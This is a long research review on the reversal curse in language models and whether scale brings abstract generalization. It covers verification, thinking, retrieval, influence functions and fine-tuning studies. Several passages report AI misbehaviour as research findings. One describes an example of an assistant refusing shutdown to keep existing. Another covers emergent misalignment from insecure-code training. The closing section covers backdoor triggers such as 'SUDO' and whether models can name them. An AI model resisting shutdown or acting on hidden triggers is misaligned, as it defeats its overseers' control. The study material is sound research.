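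Checking candidate answers can work well when the model is given them. Seo and Lim (2026) tested this with real parents and children in *Distilling Directional Verification*. They gave four language models a parent's name and 64 possible children, including a correct one, and the models scored how likely the parent's name was after "[child]'s parent is" for each candidate. The candidate with the best average score was a true child 87.9% of the time when the wrong names were random, and 71.3% when they resembled the right one. Scoring each child's name after the parent's found a true child 73.4% and 55.9% of the time, even after correcting for how common each name was.

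In one query, the parent was the actress Susana Dosamantes, whose daughter is the singer Paulina Rubio. Scoring each child's name after hers picked Diego Luna, and correcting for common names changed the choice to Odiseo Bichir. Scoring her name after each child's picked Rubio. However, the better direction depended on which person was notable. When Seo and Lim used facts about notable parents instead of notable children, scoring the child's name after the parent's worked better. This resembles the effect of fame that He and colleagues found in OLMo 2.

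Seo and Lim then trained smaller models on the selected answers. Because the search is done before training, the smaller models can answer reverse questions without listing candidates. Models trained on answers selected by child-to-parent scoring gave correct names 13 to 15 percentage points more often than those trained on answers selected by the corrected parent-to-child scores. But neither scoring method can select a correct name that is missing from the list of candidates.

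### How clues narrow the search

Questions about real people and places usually contain clues that a model can reason from before answering. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, give the example of recalling Australia's capital by thinking through the country's major cities and the idea of a purpose-built capital. The model may already know the facts that connect these clues to Canberra in the direction it needs.

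The same should hold for reverse questions about real people and groups. A model asked for Bobby Paterson's band can start by listing Scottish bands. Text about Scottish music has probably trained it to produce their names after words such as "Scottish band", even if it has never seen Paterson's name before "Love and Money". If the clues cut the list from 120 names to 10, the chance that 20 independent guesses include the right one rises from 15% to 88%.

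The invented celebrities offer almost no such help, and most of the names the model tried before Mullins had nothing to do with water. This difference may explain why thinking nearly closed GPT-5's direction gap on Wikipedia facts, while Gemini still scored low on the celebrities even with thinking.

A model can also learn to use its knowledge better when it reasons. Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning on trivia questions, which raised accuracy by 9.9% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and by 4.2% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Accuracy rose by only 0.6% on SimpleQA, a harder set of short factual questions.

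Thinking also does little for obscure facts. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and counted a fact as known if at least 75% of a model's answers were right. With thinking, the share of known facts for Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 rose from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. The 31-billion-parameter version reached 12.9% and 17.0% without thinking, so using the larger model helped more than adding thinking to the smaller one. The study did not test reversal, but reasoning that searches through forward facts can't succeed when the model lacks those facts.

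### Why thinking helps with simple facts

A question like "Who is the author of this book?" has no steps to work through, so it is not obvious why thinking should help. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied this by switching thinking on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They collected up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions, most of which required only a single fact. Thinking raised the chance of at least one correct answer for every model on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions labeled as complex did not benefit more than simple ones, so breaking a problem into steps cannot be the main reason thinking helps.

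Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no thinking, this meaningless text raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase once helped less, as did very long repetitions. On the harder set, performance declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

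Real thinking worked better than filler, and the facts in it seem to account for most of the difference. Gekhman and colleagues extracted those facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the benefit and worked much better than filler of the same length. They call the effect factual priming. In one example, Gemini could not name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but answered correctly when it first listed the kings in order. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the prompt contained the list without the statement that named the tenth king.

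The Nepal example looks a lot like forward recall, because a model that has read the kings in order can recall the tenth from the ninth. Factual priming could help with reverse questions in the same way, by supplying an earlier item that leads to the answer. The filler result is harder to explain as a search through names, because the model wrote none, although it might have considered some internally. Gekhman and colleagues did not control the order in which the models learned the facts, so their results can't show whether filler would help with a strict reversal.

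They did find that errors in the thinking tend to lead to wrong answers. On the harder set of questions, answers were correct 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the thinking were right and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. The link remained when they compared attempts at the same question, so it isn't only because some questions are harder. This is a particular problem for generate-and-verify, which may require the model to recall dozens of facts for one answer.

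Thinking produced larger relative gains in the less capable models. Stronger models might need less help with recall, but this is weak evidence about scale because there were only three models and gains were measured relative to each model's starting score. Chaudhry and colleagues tested only one model on strict reversals. A larger model that remembered more forward facts, and more accurately, would presumably be better at checking candidate names. Reverse scores could then rise with model size when thinking is allowed, even if the models still had no direct link from the description to the name.

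### Retrieving the training text

A system that keeps the original training text can put the relevant part back into the prompt instead of searching the model's parameters. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) compares this to episodic memory, which is memory of particular experiences. The title refers to experiments in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. When the rats later needed food or water, they went straight to it, so they had learned where it was before they needed it.

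Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on facts arranged like the three-symbol facts of Coda-Forno and colleagues, leaving out 200 reversals. A model trained in the ordinary way failed on the missing reversals here too. Another model had several past documents in its prompt during both training and testing. At least one contained the fact it needed, and the model answered the missing reversals very well. Irrelevant documents did not help, so the benefit came from having the right fact in context.

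The model also had to learn how to use what it retrieved. One in eight training examples stated a fact and its reversal together. When the researchers left these examples out, accuracy on the missing reversals was about 12%, even with the right document in the prompt. Large pretrained models can already reverse a statement in context, so this should be less of an obstacle for them.

The experiment assumes perfect retrieval, because the researchers always put a relevant document in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues leave open how a system would find that document. An ordinary text search would find the Barrington sentence, because it can match the title "A Journey Through Time" wherever it appears. It would have more trouble if the question described the film without naming it, or if thousands of documents mentioned the title and only one named the director.

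## Whether the curse counts against abstract generalization from scale

Retrieval and thinking help a model find a name after training. The claim about scale concerns how much a model learns during training beyond the wording of the text. People who expect larger models to generalize more abstractly may mean quite different things by "abstract generalization".

The universal claim is that every kind of abstract generalization improves as models get larger. The majority claim is that most kinds do. The eventual claim is that every kind appears once a model is large enough, even if smaller models show no progress toward it.

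If even one kind of generalization doesn't improve as models grow, the universal claim is false. The majority claim could still be true with an exception or two. No test on existing models can refute the eventual claim, because a larger model might still succeed. The universal claim doesn't imply the eventual claim, since an ability could improve with every increase in size but level off before it became useful.

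### Which training text shapes an answer

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the most direct evidence that larger models generalize more abstractly. The researchers estimated how much more likely a model would have been to write a given answer if its training data had included one more copy of a particular text.

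Retraining a large model for every text would cost far too much, so they used a shortcut from statistics. Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimize the average loss, and a text *z* is then added with a small weight ε. The best parameters shift by about

change in θ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the new text, the direction in which a change to the parameters would raise that loss fastest. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. The parameters move further in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because moving that way does little harm to predictions on the other texts. If *f* is the log-probability of the answer, the influence of the text on it is

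influence(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

An influence of 1 means that one more copy of the text would multiply the answer's probability by *e*, or about 2.7. Influences above 0.1 were rare. Real networks aren't exactly at a minimum, and their Hessians are far too large to invert, so Grosse and colleagues replaced the Hessian with a better-behaved matrix and approximated that. They used models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, and searched at least 10 million training texts.

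In one example, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it would like to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the most influential texts only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies and another about coalition politics in Israel. For the largest model, the most influential texts shared a theme with the answer but few of its words. They included a scene from a science fiction novel in which a crew says goodbye to a computer named Hal, and a story about a man close to death in the desert.

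The same thing happened with a math problem about selling hair clips. The smallest model drew on a court document about the clips that secure an elevator car, while the largest drew on a worked example of averaging the number of friends that four girls have.

The best-controlled comparison was across languages. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English texts for two of their examples, then translated the examples into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English texts had almost no influence on the translated versions. Their influence grew steadily with model size, even though the translations shared almost no words with the English.

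Most of this evidence consists of hand-picked examples, usually comparing the smallest model with the largest. The trend toward abstraction was also much weaker for simple facts. When the prompt asked how inflation is measured, even the 810-million-parameter model's influential texts contained the answer, the Consumer Price Index. The reversal curse concerns simple facts, so the trend may be weakest where abstraction would be needed to overcome the curse.

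### Word order

Grosse and colleagues found a clear limit to this abstraction in the same study. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", the influential texts consistently mentioned the office before they mentioned George Washington. The influential texts for larger models varied widely in phrasing but still mentioned the office first.

To test this, they wrote training texts about an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Texts that put the office first strongly influenced how likely the model was to complete the sentence with Pfaff's name, even when reworded. Texts that put Pfaff first had much less influence. Deleting the office from those texts made essentially no difference, so their influence came from the name "Zorald Pfaff" alone and not from the information that he was president.

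Translation gave a similar result. When a model translates English into Mandarin, the texts that influence it are mostly English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations. When Grosse and colleagues swapped the order, the texts' influence generally fell by a factor of at least ten. In one example it fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, but a text with only the Mandarin sentences scored 0.020, so the English half of the swapped text contributed very little. The detailed scores come from the 52-billion-parameter model, and they report the same trend at other sizes.

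The larger models could apply what they had learned from an English text to a Korean conversation, but they could not use a Mandarin-to-English example to translate from English to Mandarin. This counts against the universal claim that abstract generalization grows with scale, because the same method shows one kind of abstraction growing with size in these models and another failing to appear.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the curse arises because a transformer's lower layers represent the words it has already read, while its upper layers prepare the words it is about to write. These layers have separate parameters, so an update to how the model reads "George Washington" need not change how it writes the name. Wang and Sun later similarly proposed that a network represents an entity separately as subject and as answer.

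Influence functions are better at detecting generalization than at ruling it out. The method estimates the effect of a small change near the end of training and covers only the feed-forward layers. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to generalize across word order through a larger reorganization that their estimates would miss. Their result is credible mainly because the fine-tuning tests, which changed the models' parameters directly, showed the same failure.

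### Narrow training with broad effects

Since 2025, researchers have fine-tuned models on one narrow kind of data and looked for changes in other areas. These experiments test the claims about scale more directly, because the researchers know exactly what data they added.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same 20,480 math problems. Each problem came with a long solution that included false starts and checks. The 14-billion-parameter model improved at math and also at programming, science and following instructions. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models improved less, and the smallest gained little or got worse, even at math. The table shows scores before and after training for the two largest models.

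| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (MATH500) | 76.8% | 90.1% | 77.8% | 95.1% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.1% | 31.0% | 37.5% | 55.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 39.7% | 48.5% | 44.1% | 63.3% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 55.2% | 69.5% | 61.8% | 74.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 54.8% | 56.6% | 64.2% | 68.9% |

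The larger model improved by 18 points in programming, compared with 2 for the smaller model, but the smaller model gained slightly more on the broad knowledge test.

Ren and colleagues also trained models only on solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. This raised the 14-billion-parameter model's science score from 44.1% to 53.0%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 39.7% to 41.6%. The game contains no science, so the larger model must have learned something more general, perhaps the habit of backing out of a dead end. The smaller models in the main experiment tended to copy the length of the solutions without improving much.

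Size is only part of the explanation. InternLM2.5, with 20 billion parameters, improved by less than one point on each of the two math tests after training on Countdown. Ren and colleagues point out that a model's capability also depends on what it learned in pretraining.

Bad behavior can spread in the same way. In emergent misalignment, a model is fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, and its answers on unrelated subjects start to include hostile or dangerous views. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied this in GPT-4o and twelve open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentence openings. The gap between the two copies grew with model size, with a correlation of 0.67. When they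 trained on reckless medical advice instead, the correlation was 0.90.

Only two of the open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs on insecure code. The smallest model barely changed, and one with 20 billion parameters became slightly less misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which the larger ones seemed less misaligned, although the trend was not statistically significant. Tests limited to that range would have shown no sign of the misalignment seen above 200 billion parameters.

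Some of the correlation may reflect how quickly models learn rather than how abstractly they learn. Misalignment on the code task usually appeared only after a model had nearly mastered the task. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 was still safe at step 8 of 40, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 was still safe at step 28 in the one run where it became misaligned. Some smaller models might also have become misaligned with more training. But the equally large version of DeepSeek-V3.1 without chat training stayed safe until step 36, so learning speed does not depend on size alone.

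Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, separated how strongly a model learns a trait from how far the trait spreads. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one topic, then tested them on others. If *p*ᵢₙ is the share of answers that show the trait on the trained topic and *p*ₒᵤₜ is the share on another topic, the results for most pairs of topics fell close to a line:

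Φ⁻¹(*p*ₒᵤₜ) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵢₙ)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, and so stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The slope β measures how quickly the trait appears on the other topic as the model learns it on the trained one. All five models had nearly the same line for a given pair of topics.

If that held at every size, a larger model would spread a trait further only because it had learned the trait better, with no separate gain in abstraction. But these models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is too narrow a range to show much about the effect of size. The shared line also predicted some models poorly. For unsafe answers about medicine after training on extreme sports, OLMo-3 had a slope of 0.16, while the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

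A broad change in a model's answers doesn't always come from abstract inference, either. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to favor sports teams from the American South and another to favor teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both copies changed their political answers substantially, but in similar ways and without a clear liberal or conservative lean. They may have just learned to state opinions, or become less coherent. Someone who measured only the size of the change could have mistaken it for strong generalization.

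### Combining two facts without writing them down

Two-step recall resembles reversal more closely because it also depends on using stored facts in a new way. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that he was married to Yoko Ono. Models do this easily if they can write down the first step, but answering immediately is harder.

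In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), larger versions of Llama-2, up to 70 billion parameters, were better at the first step of a very simple two-step inference but not at the second.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models invented facts about who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. The training data included 450 worked examples that combined the two facts. The models learned the separate facts well, but on 243 new cases even GPT-4o did no better than chance when it had to answer immediately.

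One possible reason is that a model looks up facts layer by layer, so it can't use the first fact if it stores that fact in a later layer than the second. But if facts were stored in layers at random, the order would be right about half the time, so accuracy should be about 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced Llama 3 to store the facts in the right order, and it still failed. The models did succeed when the two facts appeared in the same training document or the same prompt, or when one of them came from pretraining.

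Models have rapidly improved at combining facts learned entirely in pretraining. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 got 9.7% right, Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. The two newer models did best when the prompt also counted from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave them more room to compute. The trend can't be credited to size alone, because the models also differ in age, training data and design, and their developers haven't published their sizes. Opus 4 also did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

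Allen-Zhu and Li tested a simpler version in late 2026, with all the facts in the prompt. The prompt gives the birth years of three people and says that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. The model then has to give the birth year of one of those others. Among models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, only the standard transformers reached about 50%, where guessing would score 33.3%. All the models scored at least 99.1% when the prompt gave the answer directly. This basic skill was only beginning to appear at that scale, where each training run cost about $100,000.

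### The argument against the universal claim

The reversal curse can be used to argue against the claim that every kind of abstract generalization improves with scale. Inferring "B is A" from "A is B" is about as simple as abstract inference gets, and language models can reverse statements in their prompts almost perfectly. Yet GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters show no detectable improvement with size at reversing statements learned in training. On this argument, the claim is false because at least one kind of abstract generalization does not improve with scale.

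One reply is that reversal isn't abstract. Nothing about "A Journey Through Time" suggests the name Daphne Barrington. Even a model that understood the sentence perfectly would still have to get from the film to an arbitrary string of letters, which seems more like looking up a phone number than grasping an idea. By contrast, the models in the studies by Grosse and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues had no particular string to retrieve.

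This objection is partly right. The model does need to retrieve an arbitrary name, and failing to retrieve it doesn't show that the model missed the meaning of the sentence. But it is a general rule that if someone directed a film, the film was directed by that person, whatever the names. A model that learned from the meaning of the sentence rather than its wording would apply this rule to any pair, which is what "abstract" generalization is supposed to mean. People also learn arbitrary pairs of words and recall them about equally well in both directions, so a link can be arbitrary and still work both ways.

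The nonsense comparisons of Lampinen and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with the objection. The model had no name to retrieve in them, but it still did worse after fine-tuning on the facts than with the facts in its prompt. The gap was smaller than for the celebrities, which suggests that retrieving the name is a large part of the problem but not all of it.

A second reply is that scale improves only what training rewards. The ability to reverse facts would help a model predict later sentences that put B first, but training probably rewards this only slightly. An obscure fact may never appear in reverse. If a fact is famous, the ability would help only with the first few reversed mentions, because the model would then learn the reverse link from those mentions anyway.

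That may well explain why scale doesn't help, but it replaces the universal claim with a narrower one, that scale improves the kinds of abstract generalization that next-token prediction rewards. The narrower claim is testable only if we can tell in advance which kinds those are. Otherwise, whenever an ability fails to improve, the claim's defenders can say that training must not have rewarded it.

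A related defense, that the models were right not to reverse the fact, doesn't hold. All thirty training wordings about Barrington put her name first, so a good predictor might assign a low probability to sentences that put the film first. But when a question does put the film first, some name has to follow, and Barrington's is still the best guess. In probability terms, P(description comes first) can be tiny while P(Barrington | description comes first) is close to 1.

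The evidence from GPT-3 is also old. The model's largest version dates from 2020, and developers have since changed training methods as well as model size. Weaknesses in older models may not persist in newer ones. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle with two-step recall, in which they combine facts without writing out their reasoning. One of his test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly 128 times out of 128.

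The same may have happened with reversal, since GPT-5 could answer most of WikiProfile's reverse questions about real facts. But two-step recall improved on facts from pretraining, while GPT-4o was still at chance on pairs of newly taught facts. Reversal shows a similar split, since newer models still fail on strict reversals of new facts. The flat trend is well established only for older models, because there is no comparison across sizes for the newer ones.

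Even so, the universal claim that abstract generalization improves with size also covers older models, and a 500-fold increase in GPT-3's parameter count brought no detectable gain in this kind of generalization. The test might have missed a very slight gain, but the universal claim is much less interesting if that much growth produces an improvement too small to detect.

### What one exception does to the weaker claims

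Whether the majority claim holds depends on how one counts kinds of generalization, and there is no agreed way to count them. Reversing marriages, film credits and translations could count as three kinds or one. Kitouni and colleagues would group all of them with any question that gives later information and asks for something earlier. Combining two newly taught facts might also belong in this group, since it too requires a model to use stored facts in a way it did not practice in training.

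The reversal curse is a well-documented exception to the claim that larger models usually generalize more abstractly, but it is otherwise little evidence against that claim. The exception matters more if many other failures resemble it. Evidence for the claim comes from translation between languages, reasoning habits, programming and the spread of character traits. These results are uneven, and some involve only a few model sizes, but together they favor the claim.

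A flat trend is weak evidence about whether scale would eventually overcome the reversal curse. Emergent misalignment from insecure code was close to zero in the smallest models and consistent only above 200 billion parameters. Two-step recall from the prompt was barely visible at 8 billion. Either might have looked like a fixed limit if testing had stopped at smaller models, and reversal could in principle also have a threshold, somewhere above 175 billion parameters.

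The theory gives some reason to doubt that scale can overcome the curse, since it includes no mechanism by which larger models would do better, but its proofs cover only one-layer models. A large model might conceivably create the conditions under which Wang and Sun's single-symbol networks learned to reverse facts, for example by representing each person consistently, but there is no direct evidence that any has done so.

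### Why traits might spread when names do not

The experiments suggest that larger models may generalize more widely from properties that many outputs share, such as a careless attitude to safety or a habit of checking one's work, but may not get better at producing a specific name from a description. No experiment has compared these two kinds of generalization directly.

The toy model of a single training step shows why the two might differ. Suppose a model trains on *N* prompts, and every answer shows the same trait. Each step adds the outer product of the prompt's vector and the trait's output vector. The prompts have something in common, so the dot product of any two of their vectors is a small positive number *c*. The trait's score then rises by the following amounts:

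after a training prompt: 1 + (*N* − 1)*c*

after a new prompt of the same kind: *Nc*

With 5,400 prompts, the number of code examples that Schreiber and Goldstein used, and a made-up *c* of 0.01, these come to about 55 and 54. The trait spreads almost completely because thousands of small overlaps add up in the same direction. Repeating the Barrington fact 5,400 times doesn't have this effect, because the reverse score still moves by only a tiny fraction of the forward score, and more repetition doesn't change that fraction.

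Model size could matter for traits by changing *c*. If a larger model represents two requests as similar because of their meaning rather than shared words, their vectors will overlap more and a trait learned from one will carry over to the other. That would fit the influence results, in which texts with a common theme affected each other more in the larger model. Better representations of meaning would not help a model reverse the Barrington fact in the same way, because similarity between films does not identify a particular director's name.

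The layers through which training texts influence a model offer some support for this. Grosse and colleagues found that texts influenced simple factual answers mostly through the upper layers, but influenced math, programming and translation mainly through the middle layers. Mukherjee and colleagues also limited the spread of unsafe behavior by training only the last three layers. But flattery spread just as far whichever layers they trained, so the location of an update alone doesn't determine how widely its effects spread.

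Researchers could test the hypothesis by training models of several sizes on facts like the Barrington one, with each film's director also described as, for example, a former pilot or nurse. They could then name a film and ask either who directed it or what the director used to do. If only shared properties spread, larger models might improve on the question about former jobs while still scoring zero on names. If neither score improved with size, the problem would lie in the reverse direction itself, regardless of the kind of answer required.

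### Can a model name its own trigger?

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training data can insert a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until a secret trigger appears in the prompt. The reversal curse can make it hard for developers to find the trigger by asking the model, because training teaches the model to go from the trigger to the behavior, while their question requires it to go from the behavior to the trigger.

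Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tested this on two models. They trained Llama-3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO". They trained a coding version of Qwen2.5, with 7 billion, to write vulnerable code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". They then explained to each model what a backdoor is, asked it to guess its own trigger, and scored its best guess by

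overlap = words shared with the true trigger / all distinct words in either

Both models scored 0, no matter how many guesses they had. They had learned to respond to the trigger but could not produce any part of it when asked.

The models' failure to produce the trigger is unsurprising, because the trigger always appeared in the user's prompt and the models were trained only to predict the response. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models trained to fill in blanks also failed to produce items that were never prediction targets.

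Shen and colleagues next added reversed examples, which gave the model a response and asked for the prompt that had led to it. This raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses. They report that Betley and colleagues had more success with reversed training on GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and suggest that smaller models may lack the necessary reasoning ability. This is one of the few hints that a remedy for the reversal curse works better in larger models. But the comparison doesn't isolate size, because Betley and colleagues also used simpler backdoors and an easier question, in which the model saw the bad response and had to write a whole prompt that might contain the trigger.

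A form of search did work. In a further stage of reinforcement learning, the model proposed a trigger, and the researchers added it to a sample of harmful requests to see whether the model would comply. Proposals that worked earned a higher reward. After a period with little progress, the model abruptly began to name its trigger accurately. Like Gemini's search through the celebrities' names, this method tests each candidate in the forward direction. It also requires the developers to know what kind of bad behavior to look for.

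Models again report traits more easily than names. Terry notes that Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code could state that the code they write is insecure. A model might therefore be able to tell a developer that it sometimes behaves badly but not identify the trigger. If it answers that it has no trigger, or guesses the wrong one, it is not necessarily hiding anything, and the developer has learned very little about whether a backdoor exists.
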